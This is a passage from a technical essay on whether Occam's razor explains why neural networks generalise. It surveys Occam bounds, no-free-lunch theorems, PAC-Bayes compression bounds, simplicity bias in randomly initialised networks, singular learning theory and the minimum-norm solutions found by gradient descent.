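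Kelly's own defence is about inquiry over time. Suppose a machine emits a finite number of particles at irregular intervals, but nobody knows how many it will emit or when it will stop. A scientist who follows Occam's razor always answers that the total is the number seen so far, so she changes her mind at most once per particle.

A colleague who ignores the razor says "three" after seeing two particles. If no third particle appears, he must eventually go back to "two", or he will never reach the truth. A third particle may then appear after all and force him back to "three". He has now made one more change of mind than the first scientist, and each later particle can force as many changes on him as on her. Kelly proves that anyone who departs from the razor risks extra reversals of this kind. The argument does not assume that small numbers are more probable. It also avoids the problem of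 choosing a language, because the structure of the question determines which answers are simple. "Two" is simpler than "three" because a third particle would rule out "two" at once, while the evidence for "two" never rules out "three", however long we wait.

This argument does not guarantee that the current answer is correct. When the scientist says "two", a third particle may be about to arrive. The guarantee also depends on evidence of the truth eventually appearing in the data. Kelly's full rule is to choose a theory only if it is the single simplest one that fits the evidence, and otherwise to suspend judgement. In the three-bit example, "x1" and "x2" tie, so the rule would be to wait for an input such as 100. But an ordinary classifier has to give an answer anyway, and waiting would not break the tie if the source never produced such an input.

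### The Occam bound

Learning theory provides a guarantee for the next prediction that does not assume that the world is simple. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth published it in 1987 under the title "Occam's Razor". *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail and Louis, 2025) reviews the theory behind it.

We fix a description language and a length of K bits before seeing any data. Then we draw m correctly labeled training examples independently from the training distribution. The error of a hypothesis is the probability that it mislabels a new draw from the same distribution.

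Consider a single hypothesis with an error greater than ε. It gets one random example right with probability less than 1 − ε, so the probability that it gets all m right is less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most 2^K hypotheses of K bits. The probability that any of the bad ones fits all the examples is no greater than the sum of their individual probabilities, which is at most

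2^K · e^(−εm)

If we set this equal to a small number δ and solve for ε, we get

ε = (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

With probability at least 1 − δ, every K-bit hypothesis that is consistent with the training set has an error of at most ε.

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, a consistent hypothesis of 100 bits has an error of at most (69.3 + 4.6)/10,000, or 0.74%. For a hypothesis of 10,000 bits the limit is 69%, which is useless when there are two labels, since tossing a coin gives an error of 50%. The 99% confidence refers to the random draw of the training set, not to the probability that the hypothesis is correct.

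The bound limits the total error but not where the errors fall. The 100-bit hypothesis could be wrong on every input in a region that receives 0.7% of the draws. For a region of that size chosen in advance, this would be extremely unlikely, because about 70 training examples should land there and the hypothesis fits them all. But the learner chooses the hypothesis after seeing the data, so the hypothesis can be wrong wherever no training examples fell. A smaller region that receives 0.01% of the draws has a 37% chance of containing no training examples, and a hypothesis that is wrong everywhere inside it adds only 0.01 percentage points to the total error.

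The bound gives no information about inputs that the distribution never produces. If the distribution in the three-bit example never produces the four unseen inputs, the bound is equally true of all 16 consistent functions.

### Short hypotheses or few hypotheses

The length K came into the derivation only through 2^K, which limits how many hypotheses the learner could have chosen from. Shalizi (2010), in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, argues that the guarantee comes entirely from the scarcity of short hypotheses and that their simplicity is irrelevant. He imagines listing all classification rules in order and keeping only those with serial numbers of the form p^(p^p), where p is a prime no larger than the number of examples. Most of these rules are enormously long. But there are only 1,229 primes up to 10,000, so if one of the rules fits 10,000 examples, the same derivation limits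 its error to (ln 1,229 + ln 100)/10,000, or about 0.12%, which is a stronger guarantee than the one for 100-bit hypotheses.

The philosopher Daniel Herrmann developed a similar objection in 2020. Blumer and his colleagues had defined an Occam algorithm as one that runs reasonably fast and always finds a consistent hypothesis of at most ℓ^c · m^α bits, where ℓ is the length of the true rule, m is the number of examples, c ≥ 1, and 0 ≤ α < 1. The algorithm does not have to find the shortest hypothesis, which for some kinds of rule would take an impractical amount of computation. Since α is less than 1, the permitted length grows more slowly than the number of examples, so the bound on the error shrinks towards zero as examples are added. Herrmann described an "anti-Occam" algorithm that searches the same number of hypotheses, but uses the most complex ones available. If one of them fits the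 data, the bound on its error is just as good. He concluded that Occam algorithms do nothing to justify Occam's razor.

Keinath-Esmail and Louis reply that the condition "if one of them fits" is crucial. An Occam algorithm can start with the shortest hypotheses and allow longer ones until it reaches the true rule, because lengths start at zero. The anti-Occam algorithm can't start with the most complex hypothesis, because in many languages a hypothesis can have descriptions of any length. They argue that even if we allow only one description per function, a class that contains every function whose description exceeds a certain length is far too large.

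For 20-bit inputs, there are 2^1,048,576 functions, and nearly all of them have long descriptions. By the formula above, guaranteeing an error of 1% for the class of all these functions would take about 73 million examples, roughly 70 times the number of possible inputs. For the class of 100-bit hypotheses, about 7,400 examples are enough. Anyone who wants a smaller class of complex functions has to know in advance which ones to include. For almost any real task, for example, none of the 1,229 rules on Shalizi's list would fit.

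In a later update on the exchange, Shalizi says he thinks the anti-Occam algorithms are well defined but depend on the choice of language. He points out that Occam algorithms depend on it too. Keinath-Esmail and Louis nevertheless agree with Herrmann that the theorem is no evidence that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. They see it as a practical reason to search in order of length, much as someone who has lost their keys might search the nearest rooms first. They also quote Judea Pearl, whose 1978 work was the basis for the Occam bound: "[n]o logical argument can possibly connect simplicity with credibility."

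The bound seems to give a good reason to trust a short hypothesis that fits plenty of data, as long as new inputs come from the same source. It seems to give no reason to expect that a short hypothesis will fit, or to prefer the shorter of two hypotheses in a region where the data are consistent with both.

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems seem to rule out any general reason to prefer simpler hypotheses. David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved in the 1990s that, averaged over all possible two-label problems, every learner gets 50% of the unseen examples right, a result Goldblum and colleagues cite. In the three-bit example, the 16 consistent functions split evenly at every unseen input, so any answer there is right for half of them. The average score is therefore 1/2 whether a learner chooses "x1", chooses the most complicated consistent function, or tosses coins.

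In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert applies the theorem to scientists. If two scientists choose differently among the same set of favourite learning algorithms, there is no basis in advance for preferring one scientist's hypothesis to the other's. This holds even if they choose by careful testing on past data, because a policy for choosing algorithms is itself a learning algorithm.

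The average gives every labelling the same weight, and Goldblum and colleagues argue that this assumption is badly wrong for real problems. Nearly all labellings of a large dataset, like nearly all strings, have no short description, but real labels tend to be compressible. The researchers used trained networks to compress the labels of image collections and of tables from several other fields. A network that assigns probability p to the correct label allows that label to be recorded in −log2 p bits, and the total also includes the compressed network and the code for running it. Listing the 50,000 training labels of CIFAR-10 directly would take about 166,000 bits. The chance of saving even 1,000 of those bits with random labels is at most 2^(−999). The actual savings were large enough to reject, with extreme confidence, the hypothesis that the labels were random.

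They also found the same structure in data from different fields. They rearranged tables of data on flight delays and advertising clicks as images and trained convolutional networks on them. Although designed for photographs, these networks fitted correct labels more readily than random ones, and the researchers could prove that the networks would predict reasonably well. In a separate test, the language model GPT-3 gave much higher probabilities to number sequences with short formulas than to more complex ones.

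This is a good reply to the claim that the theorems make learning hopeless, but it does not show that the shortest consistent hypothesis is the right one to choose. Many other functions that fit the training data are also far more compressible than noise.

In the three-bit example, replacing the uniform average with a preference for short formulas can still leave the answers open. Suppose a formula fits the training labels, and we swap x1 with x2 and "and" with "or" throughout, and replace x3 with its opposite. For instance, "x1" becomes "x2", and "x1 and x2" becomes "x1 or x2". The new formula is the same length and also fits the training labels, but it gives the opposite answer on all four unseen inputs. Because every formula that fits has an equally short opposite, the average score of every learner remains exactly 1/2, however strongly we favour short formulas. This does not contradict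 Goldblum and colleagues, who distinguish their topic, whether a learner can do well on many different problems, from how a model behaves on inputs unlike its training data.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, respond by questioning what counts as a learning algorithm. The theorems assume that an algorithm takes in only data, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree that no such algorithm can be good at everything. But many standard methods also need the user to supply a class of hypotheses that suits the problem, and we can fairly ask such a method to do about as well as the best hypothesis in that class. A shopper might tell the program to separate the good mangoes from the bad ones with a straight line. The shopper is then responsible for knowing whether a straight line is suitable, and the program only has to find a good one. Learning theory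 includes proofs that some methods succeed at this task for any source of data, so not all learning algorithms are equally unjustified.

### Simple classes and simple functions

That guarantee holds only for a simple class. According to the central theorem of classical learning theory, a class has a finite VC dimension if and only if, with high probability, every hypothesis in it has a training error close to its true error when the training set is large enough. How many examples are needed depends on the VC dimension but not on the source of the data. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of 3, so once the shopper has eaten enough mangoes, the line that fits them best will probably be almost as accurate as the best line overall. If the good mangoes form a round patch in the middle of the square, no line will do well, but the shopper will notice because the training error will also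 be high.

In *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg (2023) finds a real but limited justification for the razor. Using a simple class of hypotheses helps us be confident of finding about the best hypothesis in that class. The argument does not assume that the world is simple, but it also does not show that the best hypothesis in the class is any good.

Modern neural networks do not fit this picture, since they can also fit random labels and so do not belong to a simple class. In August 2026, Sterkenburg and colleagues argued that many researchers have responded by switching, without noticing, from the simplicity of a class to the simplicity of an individual function. The new explanation is that a network has a very large class of functions to choose from but picks a simple one, for example one with a small norm or a short description. The classical theorem connects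 the simplicity of a class to good predictions. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for individual functions, and they think that using the word "simplicity" for both hides this gap.

Wilson would disagree that there is a gap. He holds that theorems several decades old already explain the behaviour of neural networks, and that the textbooks went wrong by concentrating on the size of the class. His main example extends the Occam bound to hypotheses that make some errors in training. Before seeing the data, we give each hypothesis h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis satisfies

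true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

If a hypothesis with a K-bit description has weight 2^(−K), ln(1/P(h)) is K ln 2, as before. With 10,000 examples, δ = 0.01 and K = 100, the square root is 6.1 percentage points. The class can be infinite and can include functions that fit pure noise, because the bound uses only the weight of the function that training found. To apply the bound, Wilson suggests training a network by any method, measuring its training error and the size of its compressed file, and putting both into the formula.

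The compression has to be drastic. The smallest network in the random-label experiments of Zhang and colleagues had about 1.2 million parameters. If we store each one in 32 bits, the square root for 50,000 examples comes to about 16, or 1,600 percentage points, which is useless. To get 50 points, we would have to compress the network to about 36,000 bits, or 0.03 bits per parameter. Wilson reports that methods of this kind have nevertheless produced informative bounds for networks with millions and even billions of parameters.

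The bound also explains the contrast in those experiments better than capacity did. A network that fits 50,000 random CIFAR-10 labels contains enough information to reproduce them from the images, so it almost certainly cannot be compressed to much less than 166,000 bits. At that size the square root is more than 100 points, and the bound guarantees nothing. A network with the same architecture that fits the true labels may be far more compressible, so the bound can give it a good guarantee.

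Sterkenburg and colleagues acknowledge that bounds like Wilson's apply to individual functions, but reply that the assumption lies in the choice of weights P(h). The bound holds for any weights fixed in advance, even ones that favour a particular convoluted function over all short ones, but it gives a useful limit only if a function with a large weight fits the data. When the weights favour short descriptions, this happens if the problem has a solution that is short in the chosen language, which the theorem cannot establish.

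Both sides seem to be right about different questions. If someone has trained a network, compressed it to a small file and checked that it still fits the data, Wilson's bound is an excellent reason to expect a low error on new inputs from the same source. But the bound is only an upper limit on the error. If two functions fit the data, and the limit is 5% for the shorter one and 40% for the longer one, the longer one may still be more accurate. To conclude that the shorter function is the better choice, we need to know something about the problem.

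### Facts about the domain

The missing premise might be that our data are simple, even if the whole world is not. Sterkenburg and colleagues suggest that people may partly create this simplicity by deciding which categories to use, what to measure and which examples to keep. They can do so without putting the patterns in by hand. For example, an image collection in which each photograph shows one clearly visible object from one of ten categories leaves out much of what a camera might record. Sterkenburg and colleagues recognise that the suggestion is less convincing for language models, because the text on the internet was not written or arranged to make learning easy.

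A more modest option is to look for the relevant facts one domain at a time, as the philosophers Robert Batterman and James Woodward do for images. They argue that neural networks seem puzzling under classical theory because it allows for any source of data, while real photographs come from a very special kind of distribution. The brightness values of pixels are related in complicated ways that involve many pixels at once, and the statistics of images follow power laws, meaning that they change in a regular way with scale. Batterman and Woodward think deep networks succeed because they are well suited to finding this kind of structure. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that it is unclear whether the two philosophers would call a preference for such structure a preference for simplicity.

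John Norton, who holds that ordinary background facts separate "green" from "grue", also denies that any universal rule favours simple hypotheses. He thinks that a successful appeal to simplicity stands in for background facts about the subject. Someone who measures how far a spring stretches under small weights is right to draw a straight line through the points, because springs are known to stretch in proportion to small loads. The same person would be wrong to extend an equally simple line through a child's height at ages four, six and eight to predict it at thirty, because people stop growing before then.

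Sterkenburg and colleagues think Norton goes too far, because the classical argument for simple classes does not rely on any such facts. But their position on choosing between individual functions is close to his. The drawback of this view is that no general advice follows from it. A designer has to find out what is true of each domain and whether the functions the network tends to choose match it, and those facts may not extend beyond the domain. For example, what Batterman and Woodward have found out about photographs is no reason to trust a photograph classifier on handwritten digits.

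## Which functions fill most of a network's parameter space

To judge whether a network suits a domain, we need to know which functions it tends to learn, and one way to find out is to study networks before training. If most parameter settings produce simple functions, a search through them seems likely to end at a simple function. The next section covers how closely gradient descent follows this pattern.

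### Counting the functions of random networks

We draw every parameter of the network at random from a fixed distribution, such as a bell curve centred on zero. Then we run the network on every possible input and write down the labels, which identify the function it computes. We repeat this many times with fresh parameters and count how often each function appears. The share of draws that produce a function f estimates its prior probability, P(f), which also measures how much of the parameter space f occupies.

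We can work out the prior by hand for a tiny network, such as a classifier with two input bits that outputs 1 when w1x1 + w2x2 is positive. We draw the two weights independently from the same distribution, which is symmetric around zero.

| Weights | Outputs for 00, 01, 10, 11 | Function | P(f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| both positive | 0111 | x1 or x2 | 1/4 |
| both negative | 0000 | always 0 | 1/4 |
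| w1 positive, w2 negative, w1 larger in size | 0011 | x1 | 1/8 |
| w1 positive, w2 negative, w2 larger in size | 0010 | x1 and not x2 | 1/8 |
| w1 negative, w2 positive, w2 larger in size | 0101 | x2 | 1/8 |
| w1 negative, w2 positive, w1 larger in size | 0100 | x2 and not x1 | 1/8 |

There are 16 Boolean functions of two bits, so a uniform choice would give each a probability of 1/16. Here only six of them ever occur, and "x1 differs from x2" is not among them.

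In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) applied the procedure to a network with seven input bits and two hidden layers of 40 units. This network can compute almost all of the 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) functions of seven bits. In ten billion draws, some functions came up repeatedly. If all the functions were equally likely, almost certainly none would have come up twice. When the researchers ranked the functions from most to least common, the probability of the function at rank r was close to 1/(89r). By this formula the most common function takes up about 1% of the parameter space. If the pattern also holds for functions too rare to observe, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude.

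All the common functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. The study's version of this measure averages the number of pieces in the string and in its reverse, then multiplies that average by 7, the logarithm of the string's length. The function "x1" of seven bits scores 21, and a constant function scores 7 by definition.

### Why common functions should be simple

*Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (Dingle, Camargo and Louis, 2018) gives the theoretical argument. It adapts the coding theorem, which applies to universal machines running random programs, as in Solomonoff's prior. For these machines, the probability of an output x lies between 2^(−K(x)) and a constant multiple of that value, where K(x) is the length of the shortest program that produces x. A network is not a universal machine, but a weaker form of the upper limit still applies.

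Suppose a network computes f in one of every 1,000 draws. We can write a program that contains a description of the network, goes through all its parameter settings (rounded to a fixed number of digits), and lists the resulting functions with their probabilities. A standard coding method gives each function a codeword of about 1 − log2 P(f) bits, so common functions get short codewords, and this f gets one of about 11 bits. The program and the codeword are enough to print f, so K(f) is at most about 11 bits plus the length of the program. A function with high probability therefore cannot have high complexity.

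Since nobody can compute K, Dingle and colleagues replace it with an approximation and allow for two adjustable constants:

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f)+b)

Here K(f) is a measure such as Lempel-Ziv complexity, a and b depend on the network but not on f, and ≲ means "at most, approximately". Each additional unit of complexity lowers the limit by a factor of 2^a. Dingle and colleagues found that the formula works for several very different systems, including RNA folding, a model of the body's daily clock and a model of financial trading.

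The strict theorem gives little information about small networks, because the table of a seven-bit function has only 128 bits and the program that describes the network could easily be longer. The good fit in small systems is therefore an experimental finding, which Dingle and colleagues call perhaps surprising.

The formula also sets no lower limit on probability, so a simple function can still be rare. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019) reports that many systems have simple outputs with probabilities far below the upper limit. The odd-or-even rule, which has a short program but the highest possible sensitivity, is probably an example for ordinary networks.

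The argument also does not prove that networks are biased. The formula could hold even if all 2^128 functions were equally likely. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, point out that it predicts only the direction of a bias, and that we have to establish separately that the bias exists.

The bias is towards simple outputs only if the system itself has a short description. Dingle and colleagues tested a system that does not have one. It multiplies a string of 32 bits by a fixed matrix of random entries, each 1 or −1, and outputs 1 for each entry of the result that is not negative. Fewer than 0.1% of the outputs accounted for more than half of the inputs, so the bias was strong, but the common outputs were no simpler than the rare ones. The 1,024 arbitrary entries of the matrix determined which outputs were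 common. When the researchers instead built the matrix by repeatedly shifting one simple row, a bias towards simplicity appeared. In a neural network, the arbitrary numbers are the parameters, which we redraw each time. The fixed part is the wiring, which usually has a short description.

### How strong the bias has to be

A random network may almost always compute a complex function, even if each simple function is much more probable than each complex one, because there are far more complex functions. Each additional bit of program length doubles the number of possible programs, so the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K.

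Suppose P(f) is proportional to 2^(−αK), where α is the strength of the bias. The total probability of all functions with complexity K is then proportional to

2^K × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1−α)K)

If α is 1, the bias toward simple functions exactly cancels the increase in the number of functions at higher complexity, so every level of complexity has the same total probability. If α is 0.8, a function of 120 bits is 2^80 times less probable than a function of 20 bits. But there are 2^100 times as many functions of 120 bits, so together they are about a million times more probable than all the functions of 20 bits.

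The difference matters once we add training data. Suppose the target, the function that produced the labels, has a complexity of 40 bits, and the network has been trained on 64 of the 128 labels. One in 2^64 of all functions fits these labels, and nearly all functions are complex. If α is 1, the prior is spread evenly over about 128 levels of complexity, which gives the target a probability of about 2^(−7) × 2^(−40), or 2^(−47). The complex functions that fit have a total probability of at most about 2^(−64), so the target is over 100,000 times as probable as all of them together. If α is 0.5, the target's probability drops to about 2^(−86), and the complex functions that fit are together about four million times as probable as the target.

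### Weakening the bias

Early studies could not vary the strength of the bias towards simplicity, so some other property of networks might have been responsible for their good predictions. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2025) reports a way to vary it. Each hidden unit in a network adds up its weighted inputs and applies a fixed curve, called the activation function, to the sum. The most common activation function, ReLU, turns negative sums into 0 and leaves positive sums unchanged. An older one, tanh, squeezes every sum into the range from −1 to 1. In tanh networks, larger starting weights weaken the bias towards simplicity.

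The researchers used a network with ten layers of 40 units and seven input bits, which can compute all 2^128 functions of those bits. They estimated the prior from 10^8 random draws for each of several values of σw, the spread of the starting weights. With σw = 1, the total probability was nearly the same at every level of complexity, as if α were about 1. With σw = 8, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but complex functions are so much more numerous that a random network almost always computed one.

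They then chose target functions of different complexities and trained the networks on 64 inputs, starting from 1,000 random settings, until the networks fit every training label. They used a variant of SGD that concentrates on the examples the network has recently got wrong, because in earlier experiments ordinary SGD often failed to fit them all. When the target was simple, the σw = 8 networks made many more errors on the 64 unseen inputs than the σw = 1 networks did. Both did badly when the target was very complex.

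The σw = 1 networks most often learned a simpler function than the target, while the σw = 8 networks most often learned a more complex one. This is good evidence for the descriptive claim that networks prefer simple functions. It is less favourable to the normative claim, because any function simpler than the target that fitted the 64 labels was wrong on some other input. Mingard and colleagues acknowledge that too strong a bias would make complex functions hard to find.

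In another test, with 100 training inputs, every learned function whose complexity exceeded a chosen limit was discarded. The error was lowest when the limit equalled the target function's complexity. With a lower limit, the learners usually could not fit the data. Raising the limit above the target's complexity made a learner that picks consistent functions at random steadily worse, but hardly affected the σw = 1 networks, because they rarely found more complex functions. In 10,000 attempts, the σw = 1 networks found no functions with a complexity above about 70, and the σw = 8 networks found none below about 70.

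Larger starting weights might also make training worse for reasons unrelated to the prior. To check how much the prior explained, the researchers predicted the complexity of the learned functions without using any trained networks. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random training examples with probability of about (1 − ε)^m. They calculated this probability for the most accurate functions at each level of complexity and multiplied it by the prior probability of that level. The predictions captured the main differences between the two kinds of trained network, which makes it more likely that the weaker bias was the main cause of the errors.

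### Results on images

Mingard and colleagues also trained tanh networks with layers of 200 units on 1,000 images from MNIST and 5,000 from CIFAR-10. Test error again rose with σw, and also with the number of layers. They could not count functions for these networks, so they measured complexity by how often a small change to an image changes its label. By this measure, random networks with σw = 2 were much more complex than those with σw = 1. The advantage of small starting weights shrank when the researchers made the target more complex by replacing a quarter or half of the MNIST training labels with wrong ones. These results resemble the ones for seven bits, but they are correlations, since the researchers could not calculate the predictions from the prior.

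Valle Pérez and colleagues had already used the prior to derive guarantees for image classifiers. Their guarantee resembles the bound that Wilson recommends, with the prior probabilities P(f) as the weights. What matters is P(U), the total prior probability of all functions that fit the training labels. With m training examples, the average error ε of a function drawn from the prior, restricted to those that fit, satisfies

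−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1)

with probability at least 1 − δ. The researchers divided the images into two classes, trained on 10,000 of them, and estimated P(U) using a Gaussian process, which matches the behaviour of very wide networks. For a convolutional network the limit was 13.4% on MNIST, where the actual error was 2.3%, and 48.5% on CIFAR-10, where it was 32.0%.

The MNIST limit corresponds to a P(U) of roughly e^(−1,400). If all labellings were equally likely, P(U) would be 2^(−10,000), or about e^(−6,900). The prior therefore strongly favours the correct labels of handwritten digits over random ones. However, the limits are guarantees for trained networks only if training picks functions in proportion to the prior.

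### Whether small networks are good evidence

One referee of the 2025 paper called its seven-bit network "extremely unrealistic" and recommended rejection, according to the *Peer Review File* published by *Nature Communications*. In their published reply, the researchers compared the network to the Ising model, a highly simplified model of magnets that physicists use to study real ones. They argued that 2^64 functions fit the 64 training labels, which is more than enough to raise the question of why a network ends up with a good one. Calculations for infinitely wide networks gave similar results.

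The referee still opposed publication after reading this reply. The researchers then added an experiment with 128 input bits. A network with ordinary starting weights predicted well on simple targets, but one with slightly larger starting weights did not predict well on any target. This test makes it less likely that the effect is peculiar to seven bits, but the inputs are still bit strings and the targets are still artificial.

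Another referee asked what the study added, since theorists already understand very wide networks fairly well. These networks behave like an older class of methods, which predict well when the target can be expressed using a few of the patterns they favour most. The researchers replied that this theory can be used to calculate the error but does not explain why the patterns a network favours match real tasks. They argued that explaining this also requires looking at the functions the network could have learned but did not. The referee accepted this and recommended publication.

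The choice of complexity measure seems to be less of a problem than the size of the networks. Valle Pérez and colleagues obtained similar results when they measured complexity by the length of the shortest logical formula they could find for a function, and by the function's sensitivity to flipped input bits. The Lempel-Ziv measure depends on the order of the inputs, but they report that the effect is negligible for simple orderings. However, these measures are correlated, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem.

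Valle Pérez and colleagues also tested trained networks on target functions generated by random networks. Some of these functions had the highest possible Lempel-Ziv complexity, yet the trained networks predicted them better than chance, which they could not do for truly random functions. Valle Pérez and colleagues infer that networks respond to a kind of simplicity that the measure misses. Alternatively, networks may easily learn whatever functions similar networks tend to produce, whether or not we would call those functions simple.

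### Functions that are almost constant

A function that gives the same label to nearly every input is simple by almost any measure. If random networks merely tended to produce such functions, they would appear to favour simplicity, but this bias would help little on a task where half the labels are 0 and half are 1.

Mingard, Skalse and colleagues confirmed this tendency for the same kind of classifier with n input bits, which answers 1 when a weighted sum of the bits is positive. They proved that the number of inputs with label 1 is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 2^n − 1. In the proof, they first fixed the sizes of the weights and then chose their signs. The 2^n combinations of signs are equally likely, and each gives a different number of ones. In the two-bit example, when w1 is larger in size than w2, the four combinations give 3, 2, 1 and 0 ones.

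For seven bits, the function that is always 0 therefore has a probability of 1/128, whereas a uniform choice among all functions would give it 2^(−128). Functions with exactly one 1 also have a total probability of 1/128, but this classifier can compute seven of them, so they average 1/896 each. Far more functions have about 64 ones, and their average probability is much smaller. The researchers also proved that adding ReLU layers to very wide networks strengthens the preference for lopsided functions.

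But lopsidedness is only part of the explanation. Among functions with the same number of ones, some were still much more probable than others, and these were often simpler. This second bias was weaker when the weights were drawn from a uniform distribution than from a bell curve. In a separate test, Valle Pérez and colleagues trained networks only on targets with exactly 64 ones and 64 zeros. The error still rose with the complexity of the target, and for some simple targets the networks did better than a learner that picks at random among functions that fit the training data. A preference for constant answers cannot explain these results. But it may account for a good part of the 39 orders of magnitude in P(f), in which case that range exaggerates how much the bias helps on balanced tasks.

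### The choice of activation function

The results for tanh networks suggest that not all neural networks have a strong bias towards simplicity. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) examined this across many network designs. They drew random weights for networks that take two numbers as input, evaluated each network on a grid of points, and displayed the outputs as a grey image. They measured complexity by the share of high-frequency waves in the image, by the degree of the polynomials needed to describe it, and by how well it compressed. The three measures agreed closely.

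ReLU networks almost always produced smooth images, regardless of how many layers they had or how large their weights were. With tanh, sine or bell-shaped activation functions, the images became much more complex as the researchers added layers or enlarged the weights. This is partly because ReLU has no natural scale. Doubling the input to a ReLU unit doubles its output, so if there are no thresholds, doubling all the weights changes the size of the network's output but never its sign. A tanh unit with large weights acts more like a switch, and several layers of switches can change the final output many times within a small range of inputs.

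Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network to a standard size, removed the influence of large weights on complexity. Residual connections, which let a signal bypass a layer, kept complexity low for every activation function. Multiplying internal signals by one another, as networks with attention do, increased complexity. The number of units per layer made no difference.

Teney and colleagues also built a network with no bias toward any frequency. With random weights, its output looks like white noise. Gradient descent can train it, but they found it useless in practice. They conclude that networks are biased toward a level of complexity that depends on their design, and that popular components happen to set this level low. They also argue that designs biased toward complex functions can do better on some tasks.

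The title of the 2025 paper therefore applies only to some networks. An Occam's razor seems to be built into ReLU networks and into tanh networks with small starting weights, but not into neural networks in general. Networks may suit real tasks partly because engineers kept the components that worked. We also can't infer much about an untested design from results for another.

### Volume and singular learning theory

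Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory gives a geometric explanation of why some functions fill more of parameter space than others. Suppose two parameters, a and b, each lie between −1 and 1, and consider the region where the error is at most 0.0001. If the error is a² + b², the region is a disc with a radius of 0.01 and an area of about 0.0003. If the error is a²b², only one of the parameters needs to be close to zero, so the region is shaped like a cross and has an area of about 0.22, some 700 times larger. The second case arises when a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the correct output is always zero. Such regions are called degenerate because some of the parameters there can change without changing the function.

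The learning coefficient λ measures this effect. As the permitted error ε decreases, the volume of the region shrinks roughly as ε^λ, so a smaller λ means more volume remains. The disc has λ = 1 and the cross has λ = 1/2. In a model without degenerate regions, λ is half the number of parameters.

The theory uses λ to compare regions of parameter space after training data have arrived. The free energy of a region W is

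F_n(W) = −ln ∫_W φ(w) e^(−nL_n(w)) dw ≈ nL_n(w*) + λ ln n

Here w is a setting of the parameters, φ(w) is the prior density we draw it from, and n is the number of training examples. L_n(w) is the average training error, measured as −ln of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The integral sums over all settings in W. The best setting in W is w*, and λ is the learning coefficient at w*. The approximation holds for large n and leaves out terms that grow more slowly than ln n.

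Given the data, the probability of a region W is proportional to e^(−F_n(W)). If two regions fit 10,000 examples equally well but have learning coefficients λ of 50 and 52, the first is more probable by a factor of about 10,000², or 100 million. The learning coefficient can differ between two parameter settings of the same network, unlike the penalty in the Akaike criterion.

Joar Skalse, who worked on the 2019 result on lopsided functions, objected in 2023 that this does not explain why networks predict well. A low λ means that many nearby parameter settings do about equally well. It does not imply that the function they compute is simple or correct on new inputs. That depends on how each model turns parameters into functions, and the theory applies to good and bad models alike.

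The function that fills most of a model's parameter space need not be simple. Suppose we add one parameter s, between 0 and 1, to any network. Whenever s is above 0.01, the model outputs a fixed list of arbitrary labels instead of the network's output. The list fills 99% of the parameter space. If it fits the data perfectly, its learning coefficient is 0, the lowest possible, even though the list may be as complex as any function. The most common outputs of Dingle's random matrix are also not simple, although no one designed it to fail in this way.

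Skalse's objection seems logically right, but it leaves open whether the functions with large volumes are simple in the networks people actually use. The sampling experiments indicate that they usually are in small ReLU networks. The essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026) proposes, more ambitiously, that training is in effect a search for compact programs. Volume could explain such a search only if large regions of parameter space corresponded to short programs in networks of practical size. Counting how often each function appears under random sampling cannot test this, because almost every sample of a large network's parameters gives a function that never appears again.

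## Which fitting function gradient descent selects

In practice, people train networks by gradient descent rather than by drawing parameters at random until some setting fits the data. Gradient descent starts at one point and follows the slope of the error downhill, so the function it reaches depends on its path as well as on how much of the parameter space each function fills. In linear models, we can calculate that path exactly.

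### The smallest weights that fit

Suppose a model of the three-bit example outputs w1x1 + w2x2 + w3x3, which we write as w·x, and an output above 1/2 counts as label 1. Let the error be half the sum of (w·x − y)² over the training set, where y is the label. One step of gradient descent is then

w ← w − η Σ (w·x − y) x

Every step adds multiples of the training inputs to w, so if w starts at zero, it stays in their span, the set of their weighted sums. The first two bits are equal in all four training inputs, so w1 and w2 stay equal too. With η = 0.1, the first two steps give (0.2, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.31, 0.31, 0.14). The weights converge to (1/2, 1/2, 0).

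Other weights fit equally well. The input 001 requires w3 = 0 and the input 110 requires w1 + w2 = 1, so every vector (1/2 + c, 1/2 − c, 0) is a solution. Its squared norm is 1/2 + 2c², which is smallest when c = 0. Gradient descent has found the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm, although the error formula does not penalize the norm.

Belkin's survey *Fit without fear* (2021) gives the general argument. Let w be the fitting solution in the span of the training inputs, and let w + v be any other fitting solution. Both give the same outputs on the training set, so v is at right angles to every training input and therefore to w. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared norm of w + v is the squared norm of w plus that of v, so w has the smallest norm of all fitting solutions. Stochastic gradient descent reaches the same solution.

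The output on all four unseen inputs is 1/2, so they lie on the decision boundary, as they did for the smallest-norm classifier with the weights (1, 1). The smallest-norm solution, with norm 0.71, is the average of the two shortest rules, "x1" and "x2", whose weights (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) each have norm 1.

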